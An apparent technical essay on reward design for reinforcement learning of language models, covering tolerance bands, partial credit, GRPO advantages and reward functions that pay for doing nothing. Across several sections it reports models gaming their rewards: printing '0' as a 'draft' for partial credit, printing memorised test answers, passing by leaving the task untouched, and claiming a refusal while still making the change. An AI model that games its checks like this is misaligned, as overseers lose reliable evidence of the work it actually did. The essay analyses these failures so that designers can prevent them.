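The study had no exact-equality arm, so it compares bands only with each other and with raw error. A rough estimate suggests that few attempts would have passed an exact gate at the start of training. With the prompt used here, untrained models came within five minutes of the reference on about 6% to 9% of events. If those predictions were spread evenly over the 11 whole-minute values from five below the reference to five above, fewer than 1% of attempts would match exactly, and about 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain no match.

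Fang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Their tables hint at the noise, because some configurations appear twice under the same label with different results. One row for GRPO shows a change of −2.4% in five-minute accuracy and another shows +0.2%. For a DeepSeek model the two figures are −4.9% and −0.9%. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies. An effect of 2.9% is therefore too small to establish that the graded band beats raw error. The 10.6% loss from the binary band is larger than the discrepancies, and the loss was similar with GRPO, at 13.2%.

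Part of that loss may come from the width of the band rather than the lack of grading. The table lists only what changed in each run, so the binary run presumably kept $\delta = 30$. It would then have given the same reward for an error of one minute as for one of 29, while the main measure was accuracy within five minutes. The 30-minute column is a fairer comparison because it measures exactly what the binary run was rewarded for. The binary run was still 4.3% worse on this measure in relative terms (4.5% with GRPO), while the duplicated rows differ by only about 0.3%. So training on the graded band did better even on the binary band's own objective, as the normal example predicts when most results already fall inside a wide band.

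DAPO's dynamic sampling slightly complicates the comparison because, even in the graded runs, it discards any group whose rollouts all fall inside the band. DAPO therefore never used the graded band to rank predictions within a group of eight good ones. GRPO has no such filter, and the gap between graded and binary runs was somewhat wider under GRPO, though the difference is well within the noise.

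### Width and shape

Fang and colleagues also varied $\delta$ and $\alpha$, this time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Within 5 min | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 47.1% | 39.9 min |
| 10 | 1 | 45.4% | 38.3 min |
| 10 | 0.5 | 43.6% | 36.2 min |
| 30 | 2 | 41.8% | 38.7 min |
| 30 | 1 | 41.6% | 38.2 min |
| 60 | 0.5 | 43.4% | 36.2 min |

At $\delta = 10$, a larger $\alpha$ gave more predictions within five minutes and a higher mean error. Widening the band from 10 to 30 at $\alpha = 2$ reduced five-minute accuracy by 11.3%, about as large a drop as the Qwen model had after the switch from graded to binary. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the run with $\delta = 60$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ beat both runs at $\delta = 30$. The top row was also selected as the best of several noisy runs, which makes the others look worse by comparison than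 they are.

These figures weaken the claim that grading is the most critical part of the reward. A larger $\alpha$ brings the graded band closer to a binary one, and at $\delta = 10$ accuracy rose as $\alpha$ rose. The natural next run would have been a binary band with $\delta = 10$ or $\delta = 5$, and the study reports neither. It might have come close to the best result or even exceeded it. (How to choose $\delta$, and whether to tighten it during training, is a separate question.)

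### Why raw error did not win

A reward equal to minus the absolute error varies whenever the errors vary, so it produces almost no zero-variance groups, and it has no width to choose. Fang and colleagues avoid it as their main reward because durations have no upper limit, and they expect huge errors to make the gradients unstable. GRPO's normalization removes part of that risk, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, however large the error.

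Normalization can't restore the differences between close predictions when one error is very large. Suppose four predictions miss by 5, 10, 15 and 3,000 minutes. Their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73, so the update treats the first three as almost equally good. If the last one had missed by 20 minutes, the advantages would have been 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A band avoids this by giving the wild guess a reward of 0, the same as any other prediction outside the band.

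The rule for unreadable answers may also have hurt. When the program could not extract a number from a response, it set the error to $\delta$, presumably 30 minutes. Roughly a fifth of the trained model's predictions missed by more than that, and for those an unreadable answer would have received a better reward. The policy showed no sign of exploiting this, and in most settings the share of readable answers rose to 100%. Still, the run trained to reduce absolute error ended with a slightly higher mean absolute error than the graded run, 39.4 minutes against 38.5.

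### A band changes the goal as well as the speed

The classical regressors had lower mean errors throughout. The best regressor had a mean error of 30.9 minutes, while the best runs of the four language models had mean errors between 38 and 40 minutes. Another regressor had the highest accuracy at the 30-minute tolerance, 82.6%. The language models were more accurate only at the five- and ten-minute tolerances.

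The reward gives a reason to expect this, because errors of 100 and 3,000 minutes both fall outside the band and earn 0. The policy gains nothing by reducing a large error that stays outside the band. Suppose similar alerts preceded delays of 8, 10, 12, 60 and 110 minutes. Predicting 10 every time comes within five minutes in three of the five cases, while predicting the mean, 40, never does. A designer who rewards only predictions within five minutes therefore favors predicting 10, even though its mean squared error is 2,502, compared with 1,602 for predicting the mean.

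Replacing an exact gate with a band can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy's results are always off by 4, while another's are exactly right half the time and far off otherwise. An exact gate gives them average rewards of 0 and 0.5, but a graded band with $\delta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$ gives them 0.6 and 0.5. The steady policy is probably better for a reported measurement, but it never solves a puzzle with a single right answer. Dynamic sampling and larger groups avoid this risk because they don't change how each result is scored. Another risk is that a band wide enough to include the inaction result rewards the agent for leaving the task as it was.

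### Reading values off a chart

Some charts have no numbers printed on their bars or lines, so the reader has to estimate values from the axes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, built a test of 2,453 questions about such charts and trained models that take images as well as text to answer them. They count an answer as correct if it is within 2% of the true value, and they use the same tolerance in the reward. With $d$ for the relative error, the accuracy reward is

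$$R = \left(1 - \frac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 \text{ if } d < 0.02, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

They add 1 for the correct format.

This formula doesn't match its description. Zhang and colleagues want a penalty that rises slowly for small errors and faster towards the 2% limit, but the printed formula is steepest at zero error and flattens out at the limit. It gives an answer that is off by 1% a reward of 0.25. The reward they describe would look more like $1 - (d/0.02)^2$, a graded band with $\alpha = 2$, which would give that answer 0.75. If the code follows the printed formula, most of the reward depends on the last fraction of a percent of error, which may be finer than anyone can read from the image.

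The choice of 2% is also open to question. Zhang and colleagues say that human estimates consistently fall within 2%, but only 78.6% of the human answers in their own results did. A relative tolerance also shrinks with the value being read. On an axis from 0 to 100, a bar at 90 has a tolerance of 1.8 and a bar at 2 has a tolerance of 0.04, although both are equally hard to read.

Training began with 68,500 worked examples and continued with GRPO on 3,400 questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.9% after the worked examples and to 66.0% after GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 50.2% and then to 60.1%. No run used a binary 2% band, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from grading. The researchers had also picked GRPO questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so a binary band would have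 produced many mixed groups too.

### Similarity to a reference patch

For text and code, a designer has to define closeness before building a band. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) defined it for software repair and also ran the comparison that the transit study lacks. The model, trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads a bug report and the relevant files and writes a patch. The reference is the patch that human developers merged into the project. A response in the wrong format earns −1. Any other response earns a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the reference, computed by a standard text-comparison routine in Python.

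When Wei and colleagues replaced this score with a reward for exact matches only, the reward stayed near zero and the trained model was worse at repairing bugs. A patch may be dozens of lines long, and even a correct fix will rarely match the developers' version character for character, so almost no group of 16 rollouts would contain a match.

Similarity is only a rough guide to whether a patch works. Suppose the correct line is "if x >= 0:" and the policy writes "if x > 0:". The routine divides twice the number of matching characters by the total length of both strings, so the buggy line scores 18/19, or about 0.95. A correct fix that takes a different approach might score 0.3. Training on this score still worked, at least in part. The final model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with 500 candidate patches per issue and a step that used tests to choose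 among them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports further experiments with similarity rewards for code repair, using a 14-billion-parameter model. Semantic similarity, as judged by a language model, worked better than textual similarity. Setting the reward to 0 for scores below 0.5, as OpenEnv's Gate at 0.5 does, improved the text-based version. The researchers take this as a sign that low scores were mostly noise. For example, two patches that score 0.30 and 0.35 may differ only in how much boilerplate they share with the reference.

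### Credit for matching parts

Another kind of partial credit scores each part of a result separately, though each part must still match exactly to count. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) uses it for tool calls, the structured commands with which a language model operates other software. The reward adds up matches in the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter values, then rescales the total to a correctness score between −3 and 3. Correct format earns up to one more point.

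Suppose the reference is one call with three parameters. A response can score up to 1 point for the tool's name, 1 for the set of parameter names and 3 for the values, for a maximum of 5. The reward rescales this total to a range from −3 to 3, so a perfect call earns 3. A call with one wrong value scores 4 points and earns $6 \times 4/5 - 3 = 1.8$. A call with the right tool and parameter names but no correct value earns −0.6, and a call that matches nothing earns −3. An exact-equality gate would give these three imperfect calls the same score. Qian and colleagues compared their reward with coarser ones, including an all-or-nothing match, and found that finer grading made training more stable and more effective.

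In the earlier case of ten reported numbers, each with an 80% chance of matching, about 40% of groups of eight rollouts contain no pass if all ten numbers must match. If the reward is instead the share of numbers that match, all eight rollouts get the same score in only about one group in 10,000. But each comparison is still exact, so a value of 0.8470 gets no credit against a reference of 0.8472. A designer who wants both kinds of leniency can give each number its own tolerance band and reward the share of numbers that fall within their bands.

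*MATCH* (2026) surveys the rewards used for tool calls and finds that only some methods give partial credit. Tool-N1 uses a binary reward for the outcome, while Tool-Zero credits the parts and changes how strictly it does so as training proceeds.

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 937 customer-service tasks in which tools sometimes time out or return wrong data. A completed task earns up to 1, with deductions for length. A failed task earns partial credit, equal to 0.3 times the share of the required actions that the agent carried out. Repeated identical calls reduce both rewards. Without the partial credit, 38% of the training tasks had no variance in reward, even with 16 rollouts per group. The factor of 0.3 also limits a failed task's reward to 0.3, and a completed task earns at least that much before any deduction for repetition.

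The 38% shows the size of the problem, but Chen and colleagues don't report how much partial credit reduced it. All 16 rollouts still earn the same reward if they fail after completing the same share of the required actions. No run removed only the partial credit, and each model was trained only once, so the effect of partial credit on the trained agents is unknown.

Their training setup also discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.01. On a task with ten required actions, each action adds 0.03 to a failed rollout's reward. If one rollout of 16 gets one action further than the others, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and if two do, it is about 0.0099, so the group is discarded in both cases. If three do, it is 0.012 and the group stays. The cut-off prevents GRPO from enlarging trivial differences into full-sized updates, but on a hard task it can also discard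 the first rollout that makes progress.

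## Whether a tolerance band pays for doing nothing

Many tasks start from something that already works to some degree, such as a slow program, a faulty model or a customer's booking, so the environment has a result to score even if the agent changes nothing. If that result falls inside the tolerance band, an agent that does nothing earns the full reward. If these idle rollouts pass along with all the others, the reward is constant again, which is the problem the band was meant to solve.

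Some tasks don't have this weakness. The agent that must report 0.8472 starts with no answer, and an empty report fails however wide the band is. But a band can still reward a guess made without doing the task. Half the disruptions in the transit study lasted 13 minutes or less, so a model that always answers "13" without reading the alert is within 30 minutes of the reference at least half the time.

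### How wide a band can safely be

Let $D$ be the distance between the inaction result and the reference. A band of half-width $\delta$ around the reference excludes the inaction result if $\delta < D$. If results vary from run to run, the band also needs an allowance for noise:

$$\delta < D - k\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the inaction result and $k$ sets how rarely luck can carry an untouched task into the band. With normally distributed noise, at most about 2.3% of untouched rollouts pass when $k = 2$, and about 0.13%, or one in 740, when $k = 3$.

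Even one rollout that does nothing and passes by chance can harm training. If it is the only pass in a group of 64, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 7.9. When the other 63 rollouts made real attempts and failed, this update trains the policy to do nothing. A designer who samples many rollouts per task may therefore want $k = 4$, which lets only about one in 32,000 do-nothing rollouts pass.

The band must also be wide enough to pass work as good as the reference. If such work has the same noise, $\delta$ must be at least about $k\sigma$. Both requirements can hold only if $D$ is at least $2k\sigma$, so no width meets both when the reference is barely better than the starting point.

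### Speeding up a program

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, the reference version takes 60, and timings vary with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Four rollouts produce programs that take 100 (untouched), 97, 82 and 64 seconds. The distance $D$ is 40 seconds, so with $k = 3$ the half-width must stay below 34 seconds, and any time limit must be below 94 seconds.

| Rule | 100 s (untouched) | 97 s | 82 s | 64 s |
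| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to 60 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 105 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 66 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit rising from 0 at 94 s to 1 at 60 s | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The equality gate gives a constant reward and the 105-second limit gives a nearly constant one, but the limit is worse because it also gives the untouched program full reward. An untouched program exceeds 105 seconds about 0.6% of the time, so about 5% of groups of eight untouched programs contain a failure, to which GRPO assigns an advantage of −2.65 because of a slow timing.

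The 66-second limit is safe, and because it is three standard deviations above the reference time, a program as fast as the reference almost always passes. The 64-second program gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58, so the 82-second program, a real improvement, gets the same advantage as the untouched one.

The last rule is a one-sided graded band that starts at the edge of the safe range. It produces advantages of −0.86, −0.86, 0.12 and 1.59, so it slightly reinforces the 82-second program. The 97-second program gets no reward, which is reasonable because an unchanged program would finish that quickly by chance about 7% of the time.

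Grading the reward also limits how much of it a program can get by luck. An untouched program that happens to finish in 93 seconds gets a reward of only 0.03. But if the other three rollouts got 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would still turn this into an advantage of 1.73.

The designer also has to know the result of doing nothing accurately. Suppose they time the untouched program once, get 104 seconds, and subtract the allowance of 6 to set the limit at 98. The untouched program would then meet the limit about 16% of the time.

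If the reference took 96 seconds instead of 60, it would be only 4 seconds faster than the inaction result. The allowance for noise would be 6 seconds, so no tolerance width would be safe. Averaging nine timings per program would reduce the noise to two thirds of a second and the allowance to 2 seconds. A limit of 98 seconds would then barely be safe, because it would be three standard deviations from both the reference and the inaction result.

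### Repairing a model without damaging it

In other tasks, the agent has to keep something as it was. Suppose it must reduce a fault in a model, such as a tendency to invent citations, without lowering the model's score of 71.4 on a capability test. The inaction result then equals the reference score, so $D$ is 0 and, by the condition above, no band is safe. An equality gate is a band of width 0, so it isn't safe either. If the test is deterministic, the untouched model passes that gate every time.

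An equality gate may even reject every model except an unchanged one. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 71.1 means only three fewer correct answers than 71.4, and almost any change to a model's parameters will alter a few answers. The gate would also reject a repair that raised the score to 71.6.

Suppose half the reward comes from passing the gate and half from the fraction of the fault removed. Four rollouts end with capability scores of 71.4, 71.1, 70.9 and 62.0 and remove 0, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 of the fault, respectively. The table compares an equality gate with one that accepts a loss of up to one point. The last column multiplies the second gate's result by the fraction removed instead of adding the two. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

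| Capability score, fault reduction | Equality gate, added | One-point margin, added | One-point margin, multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71.4, 0 (untouched) | 0.50 (+1.53) | 0.50 (−0.13) | 0 (−0.93) |
| 71.1, 0.20 | 0.10 (−1.11) | 0.60 (+0.58) | 0.20 (+0.42) |
| 70.9, 0.35 | 0.175 (−0.62) | 0.675 (+1.11) | 0.35 (+1.44) |
| 62.0, 0.60 | 0.30 (+0.21) | 0.30 (−1.55) | 0 (−0.93) |

Under the equality gate, the untouched model gets the highest reward by far. Both careful repairs get negative advantages, while the repair that lost more than nine points gets a positive one. The objection that tolerance bands reward doing nothing therefore applies to the exact gate here, while the margin lets useful work compete with doing nothing.

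The margin still rewards doing nothing, because the untouched model earns 0.50 without any risk. Suppose a policy's repairs keep the capability score within the margin with probability $a$ and remove a fraction $d$ of the fault on average. Attempting a repair then earns $0.5a + 0.5d$ on average, which is more than 0.5 only if $d > 1 - a$. A policy that removes 0.35 of the fault but stays within the margin only half the time would earn 0.425, so training would push it towards doing nothing.

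Lowering the gate's weight to 0.2, with 0.8 for the reduction, cuts the reward for inaction to 0.20. But it also gives the repair that lowered the score to 62.0 a reward of 0.48, the same as the best careful repair.

Multiplying avoids both problems. Inaction earns 0, and any policy that sometimes removes part of the fault while staying within the margin earns more. In the example with $a = 0.5$ and $d = 0.35$, attempting a repair earns about 0.175 if the reduction is the same whether or not the gate passes.

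The drawback is that a ruined model also earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between damage and inaction. If damage is worse, the designer could subtract 0.2 for falling outside the margin. But if repairs that remove 0.35 of the fault stay within the margin less than about 36% of the time, doing nothing again earns more on average. A new policy's repairs may well succeed that rarely, so such a penalty is safer later in training.

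### Measuring improvement over inaction

Subtracting the inaction score from every reward has no effect on its own, so it doesn't stop the environment from rewarding inaction. The score is the same for every rollout on a task and therefore cancels within the group.

Dividing by the distance $D$ as well gives a scale on which the untouched task scores 0 and the reference scores 1. The four programs would score 0, 0.075, 0.45 and 0.90. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, uses a similar scale, running from the starting solution to the reference solution. Such a scale makes scores comparable across tasks, but within a group GRPO gives these scores the same advantages as a reward of minus the running time.

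The subtraction matters if the reward function then applies a threshold, a clip or a product. A threshold of 0.85 on this scale corresponds to the earlier 66-second limit, and the same threshold would work on other tasks with a similar ratio of noise to distance.

Clipping negative scores to 0 changes whether risks are worth taking. Suppose the agent's edits speed the program up to 82 seconds half the time and slow it down to 130 seconds otherwise. On the scale, these results score 0.45 and −0.75, which average −0.15, so doing nothing is better. With clipping, the average rises to 0.225 and attempting the edit is better. Clipping makes sense if the environment can discard a bad edit, but not if the damage is permanent.

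TraceLift, which Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, introduced, uses a product. The policy writes a reasoning trace, and a separate model with frozen parameters, the executor, reads the problem and the trace and writes the final answer. The equivalent of doing nothing is an empty trace. With three samples each, the method estimates the executor's success rate with the trace, $\hat p$, and without it, $\hat p_0$. The reward is

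$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,(\hat p - \hat p_0),$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score for the final answer, and $q$ is a quality score for the trace, between 0 and 1, from a learned reward model. The paper also clips the difference to the range from −1 to 1, which has no effect because a difference between two success rates is always in that range.

$\hat p_0$ does not cancel when traces are compared, because it is multiplied by $q$, which differs between traces. Suppose the executor succeeds two thirds of the time without a trace. A polished trace with $q = 0.9$ leaves that rate unchanged, while a rough one with $q = 0.4$ raises it to 1. Without subtracting $\hat p_0$, the products would be 0.60 and 0.40, favouring the polished trace. With the subtraction, they are 0 and 0.13, favouring the rough one.

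When a trace does harm, the product penalizes a polished trace more than a rough one. If both lowered the success rate by a third, the polished one would get −0.30 and the rough one −0.13, so the policy could reduce its penalty by writing worse. An empty trace can still get the 0.5 from the verifier if the executor solves the problem alone. On problems that the executor always solves, every trace gets 0.5 and the policy learns nothing, which seems appropriate because no trace could have helped.

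Han and colleagues tested parts of the reward on programming problems, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training reward | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 50.5% |
| Verifier only | 52.3% |
| Verifier plus quality score | 51.6% |
| Quality score times improvement, no verifier | 52.7% |
| Full reward | 54.9% |

Adding the quality score without the improvement factor did slightly worse than using the verifier alone. This fits the idea that the policy learned to write traces that look good but don't help. But that version dropped both $\hat p$ and $\hat p_0$, and no run multiplied the quality score by $\hat p$ alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing with an empty trace.

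The differences are also small compared with the noise. The four test sets appear to contain about 1,230 problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for one run. Using five samples instead of three should have made the estimate of the improvement more accurate, but the result fell to 53.2%. The researchers suggest that too much averaging weakens the signal, but chance could also explain the drop.

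### Penalties and the inaction trap

Penalties for bad actions can also favour inaction, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They study agents that must follow rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as not calling a customer outside business hours.

The trap is most likely when every attempt fails the task. Suppose the reward function subtracts 0.1 for each broken rule. Three failed attempts break three, two and one rules, while a fourth stops immediately and breaks none. The rewards are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The attempt that stopped immediately gets the strongest reinforcement. As with the small length bonus, reducing the penalty wouldn't change this.

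Li and Shi instead normalize the penalty separately from the outcome reward and apply it to the tokens of the offending action. They also give credit for specific good actions, such as completing a required check. In one experiment, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with five different signals, with three runs each. When the only signal was a penalty for proof steps that caused errors, the success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. The policy could avoid errors by not attempting any proof steps. When they added credit for progress, one run reached a success rate of 1.0, but the other two still collapsed. None of the runs using the three signals without a penalty collapsed.

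Li and Shi ran each signal only three times, and they trust only the pattern of survival, not the exact success rates. Still, all three penalty-only runs failed, which agrees with the theory. The mixed results with added credit show that a positive reward elsewhere in the function may not be enough to overcome the trap.

A low violation count is weak evidence that an agent has learned to behave well. In a customer-service experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a rule-based penalty left 0.38 violations per episode, compared with about 0.94 when the model judged its own behaviour. Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run. But average task success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, as it would be if one run always succeeded and the other two never did.

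Their results on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, are better evidence that penalties can work without making the agent passive. Adding the penalty to the outcome reward cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, averaged over five runs, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the noise. Since the agent rarely succeeded under either reward, these results don't show how a penalty affects an agent that can complete the tasks.

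The paper recommends penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. It also recommends keeping the outcome reward, pairing each penalty with credit for the corresponding good action, and showing the policy a few examples of good behaviour early in training. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, only this full combination reliably produced agents that succeeded and followed the rules.

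### When no change is the correct result

Sometimes the agent should leave the state unchanged, for example when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An environment that rewards only changes would then reinforce the wrong behaviour, but one that only checks for an unchanged state can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing.

An agent can pass by doing nothing on some tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with a stored goal state. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's replies. If the goal state equals the starting state and no text is required, an agent that does nothing passes.

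Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned immediately. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. They cite a score of 35% on the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. τ-bench measures reliability with pass^$k$, the chance that an agent passes the same task $k$ times in a row. By this measure the idle agent looks perfectly reliable, because it always passes the same tasks and its airline score stays at 38% for every $k$.

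Many agent benchmarks grade the state an agent leaves behind. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists WebArena, AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld among them. Any such benchmark will pass an agent that does nothing on tasks where the correct final state is the starting state, unless it also checks something else. Zhu and colleagues found a related flaw in WebArena, where the language model judging the answers accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

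Tasks that require no change can dominate the training updates. Suppose they make up 38% of tasks, and the policy passes half its attempts at them but only 1% of its attempts at the rest. With groups of eight attempts, about 99% of the no-change groups contain both passes and failures, and so provide a training signal, compared with about 8% of the others. Almost nine tenths of the groups that provide a signal then come from tasks where doing nothing passes. If the policy generalizes from them, it may stop attempting the hard tasks, where nearly every group fails throughout and little in training discourages doing nothing.

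The 38% also makes Li and Shi's experiment on τ-bench-style airline tasks harder to interpret. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the outcome alone raised its average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. If the environment kept the original tasks and grading, an idle agent would have scored about 0.38, so much of the gain could have come from learning to leave bookings alone. However, a policy trained on its own criticism ended at 0.00, so either the grading was different or that policy failed in some way other than inaction. The paper doesn't report a score for an idle agent, which would have helped to settle this.

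Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the results of trivial agents, including one that does nothing. Running the same test before training is also useful and takes little effort. If the idle agent passes a task that requires work, the band is too wide or the gate needs another condition. If it passes a task that requires no change to the state, the designer can multiply the result of the state check by that of a second check for evidence that the agent did the right work. For the refund request, the agent would have to look up the booking and tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable.

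The state check is still necessary, because an agent may say it refuses and then make the change anyway. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found one family of models that did this, and a grader that read only the transcript would have missed it.

Rewarding an agent for stopping carries the opposite risk, because it could encourage the agent to stop too early on tasks it could complete. For this reason, Chen and colleagues give no reward for stopping in their customer-service environment, even in episodes where every route to completing the task is blocked and the agent should pass the case to a person. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter model completed about 20% of unseen tasks when tools were failing. If a third of episodes were impossible and stopping on them earned 1, an agent that always stopped would average 0.33, while one that always kept trying would average about 0.13.

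Without that reward, stopping immediately on an impossible task earns 0, while an agent that first carries out some of the required actions can earn partial credit. Chen and colleagues use prompt instructions and practice on impossible episodes to teach stopping, but acknowledge they haven't shown that the policy learned it from the reward. Since the environment itself blocks the routes, it could instead reward stopping only after the agent has tried each blocked route, so stopping immediately would still earn 0.

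## How strict the gate should be

A band can exclude the inaction result and still accept poor work. In the earlier example, the untouched program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 60, so any time limit below 94 seconds rejects the untouched program. But a limit of 93 seconds gives full reward for a trivial speed-up. There is a serious case for setting the limit close to the reference time, or for allowing no tolerance.

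### What a wider gate rewards

Under a binary band, the policy has little reason to improve once its results reliably pass. Suppose the time limit is 66 seconds and timings vary with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A program that takes 70 seconds on average passes 2% of the time, one that takes 62 seconds passes 98%, and one that takes 60 seconds passes 99.9%. Going from 70 to 62 seconds raises the expected reward by about 0.95, but going from 62 to 60 adds only 0.02. If the reward also includes a bonus of 0.03 for short answers, and the 60-second program is too long to get it, the 62-second program has the higher expected reward, so training leaves the policy just inside the band.

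A graded band rewards improvement all the way to the reference, but as shown earlier, it can give a higher average reward to a policy that is always slightly off than to one that is exactly right half the time. If only exact answers are useful, more training on the graded band optimizes the policy further for the wrong goal.

Partial credit also fails when the policy can collect it without working on the task. *Agnostics* (2025) reports this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write Lua programs. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model's output often included a statement that it was writing a "draft", followed by a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0".

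The resulting models scored lower on two sets of Lua problems than a comparison model that apparently trained without partial credit. The gap was much larger on the set drawn from the same source as the training problems. The comparison model's name, Qwen3-4B-CF-Fortran, suggests that it was trained on Fortran. If so, training in Fortran with a strict gate led to higher Lua scores than training in Lua with a lenient one.

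The expected rewards explain why the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Suppose a real attempt passes with probability $p$ and crashes or runs out of time with probability $c$. It earns $p + 0.2(1-p-c)$ on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2, so the real attempt is better only if $p > c/4$. If 40% of real attempts crash or time out, the policy has to solve more than 10% of problems for real attempts to earn more than printing "0". With an all-or-nothing gate, a real attempt is better than a program that always fails whenever $p$ is above 0.

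### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Programming tasks usually come with a set of tests, so a designer can require a program to pass all of them or reward it for the share it passes. Developers of coding models disagree about which is better.

In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) chose the strict gate for a 14-billion-parameter model. A program earned 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. For problems with hundreds of tests, they used the 15 with the longest inputs as a proxy for the hardest. They rejected a reward of $K/N$ for passing $K$ of $N$ tests because it "may lead to reward hacking". With that reward, they expected the model to print the answers to public tests or settle for passing simple edge cases.

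The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. But Luo and colleagues report no run with partial credit, so these results don't show that the strict gate was better. The strict gate probably did little harm. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training, so even at the start the policy passed about 60% of its attempts, which gave it plenty of passes without partial credit.

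They also found that a strict gate can't make up for weak tests. On problems with few tests, the model tended to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers, so they kept only problems with at least five tests.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, compares an all-or-nothing test reward with a proportional one. Mistral's standard reward for code was 0.1 for the right format plus 0.9 for passing all 20 randomly chosen tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with a reward based on the fraction of tests passed. Training was faster and discarded a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and response length grew more slowly during training.

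Mistral's researchers suggest two reasons. Partial rewards may reinforce incorrect solutions, and they may respond to minor differences between implementations that have little to do with quality. For example, if a problem has a yes-or-no answer and half of its tests expect "No", an incorrect program that always prints "No" earns half the reward. The share of tests passed therefore measures how far a program is from correct much less reliably than the difference between 0.8470 and 0.8472 measures the error in an accuracy value.

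The 2% difference is weak evidence for a strict gate. *Magistral* mentions no repeated runs for this comparison, and reinforcement learning on code alone raised a model of the same size from 22.7% to 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, a change ten times as large. The two runs were also compared after the same number of steps. The binary run discarded more groups, so it presumably needed more rollouts to fill its batches. With an equal number of rollouts, the proportional reward might have done as well or better.

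*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), by contrast, uses a binary reward for mathematics but rewards code by the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 4 of 16 tests earns 0.25. It argues that a largely correct program which fails only on corner cases contains useful information, and that a strict gate treats it as entirely wrong. This is plausible for a program that passes 15 of 16 tests but less convincing for one that passes 4, since a program that always returns the same answer might pass that many.

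A designer can also make it harder for an agent to collect partial credit without doing the work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), an agent writes code to train a model. A reward based only on the model's test performance would be 0 unless every step worked, so the environment gives partial credit for importing libraries, loading the data, building the model, training it and running it on the test set. A separate copy of a small language model inserts print statements into the agent's code, and the environment searches the output for the printed text.

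A separate copy writes the print statements because an agent that wrote its own could report steps it had not done. An agent that learned the expected messages could still print them without doing the steps. A program can also complete every step and train a useless model, so the rewards for completing steps still need to be small relative to the reward for performance.

### The narrowest correct rule

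NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing verifiers for its NeMo Gym library, recommends starting with the narrowest correct rule. It lists the rules in this order:

1. Exact match, for closed sets of answers such as multiple-choice letters.
2. Normalized match, where differences in formatting don't matter.
3. Numeric tolerance, for floating-point results.
4. Symbolic equivalence, where different expressions can have the same value.
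5. Continuous similarity, only where correctness is naturally a matter of degree.

The advice is to choose the simplest rule "that captures all valid answers for the task", so an exact-equality gate follows it only if the gate accepts every valid answer. The checker in the study of wrongly rejected mathematics answers was too narrow by this standard.

The right tolerance also depends on why valid answers differ. NVIDIA's example code treats two numbers as matching if they differ by no more than one part in a million or by no more than 0.000001. That covers rounding, but it would reject all four reruns of the analysis with a target of 0.8472, which missed that target by 0.0002 to 0.0009 because of the random seed. NVIDIA tells designers to base tolerances on the task's units and expected precision. For reruns with new seeds, that means measuring how much the results vary.

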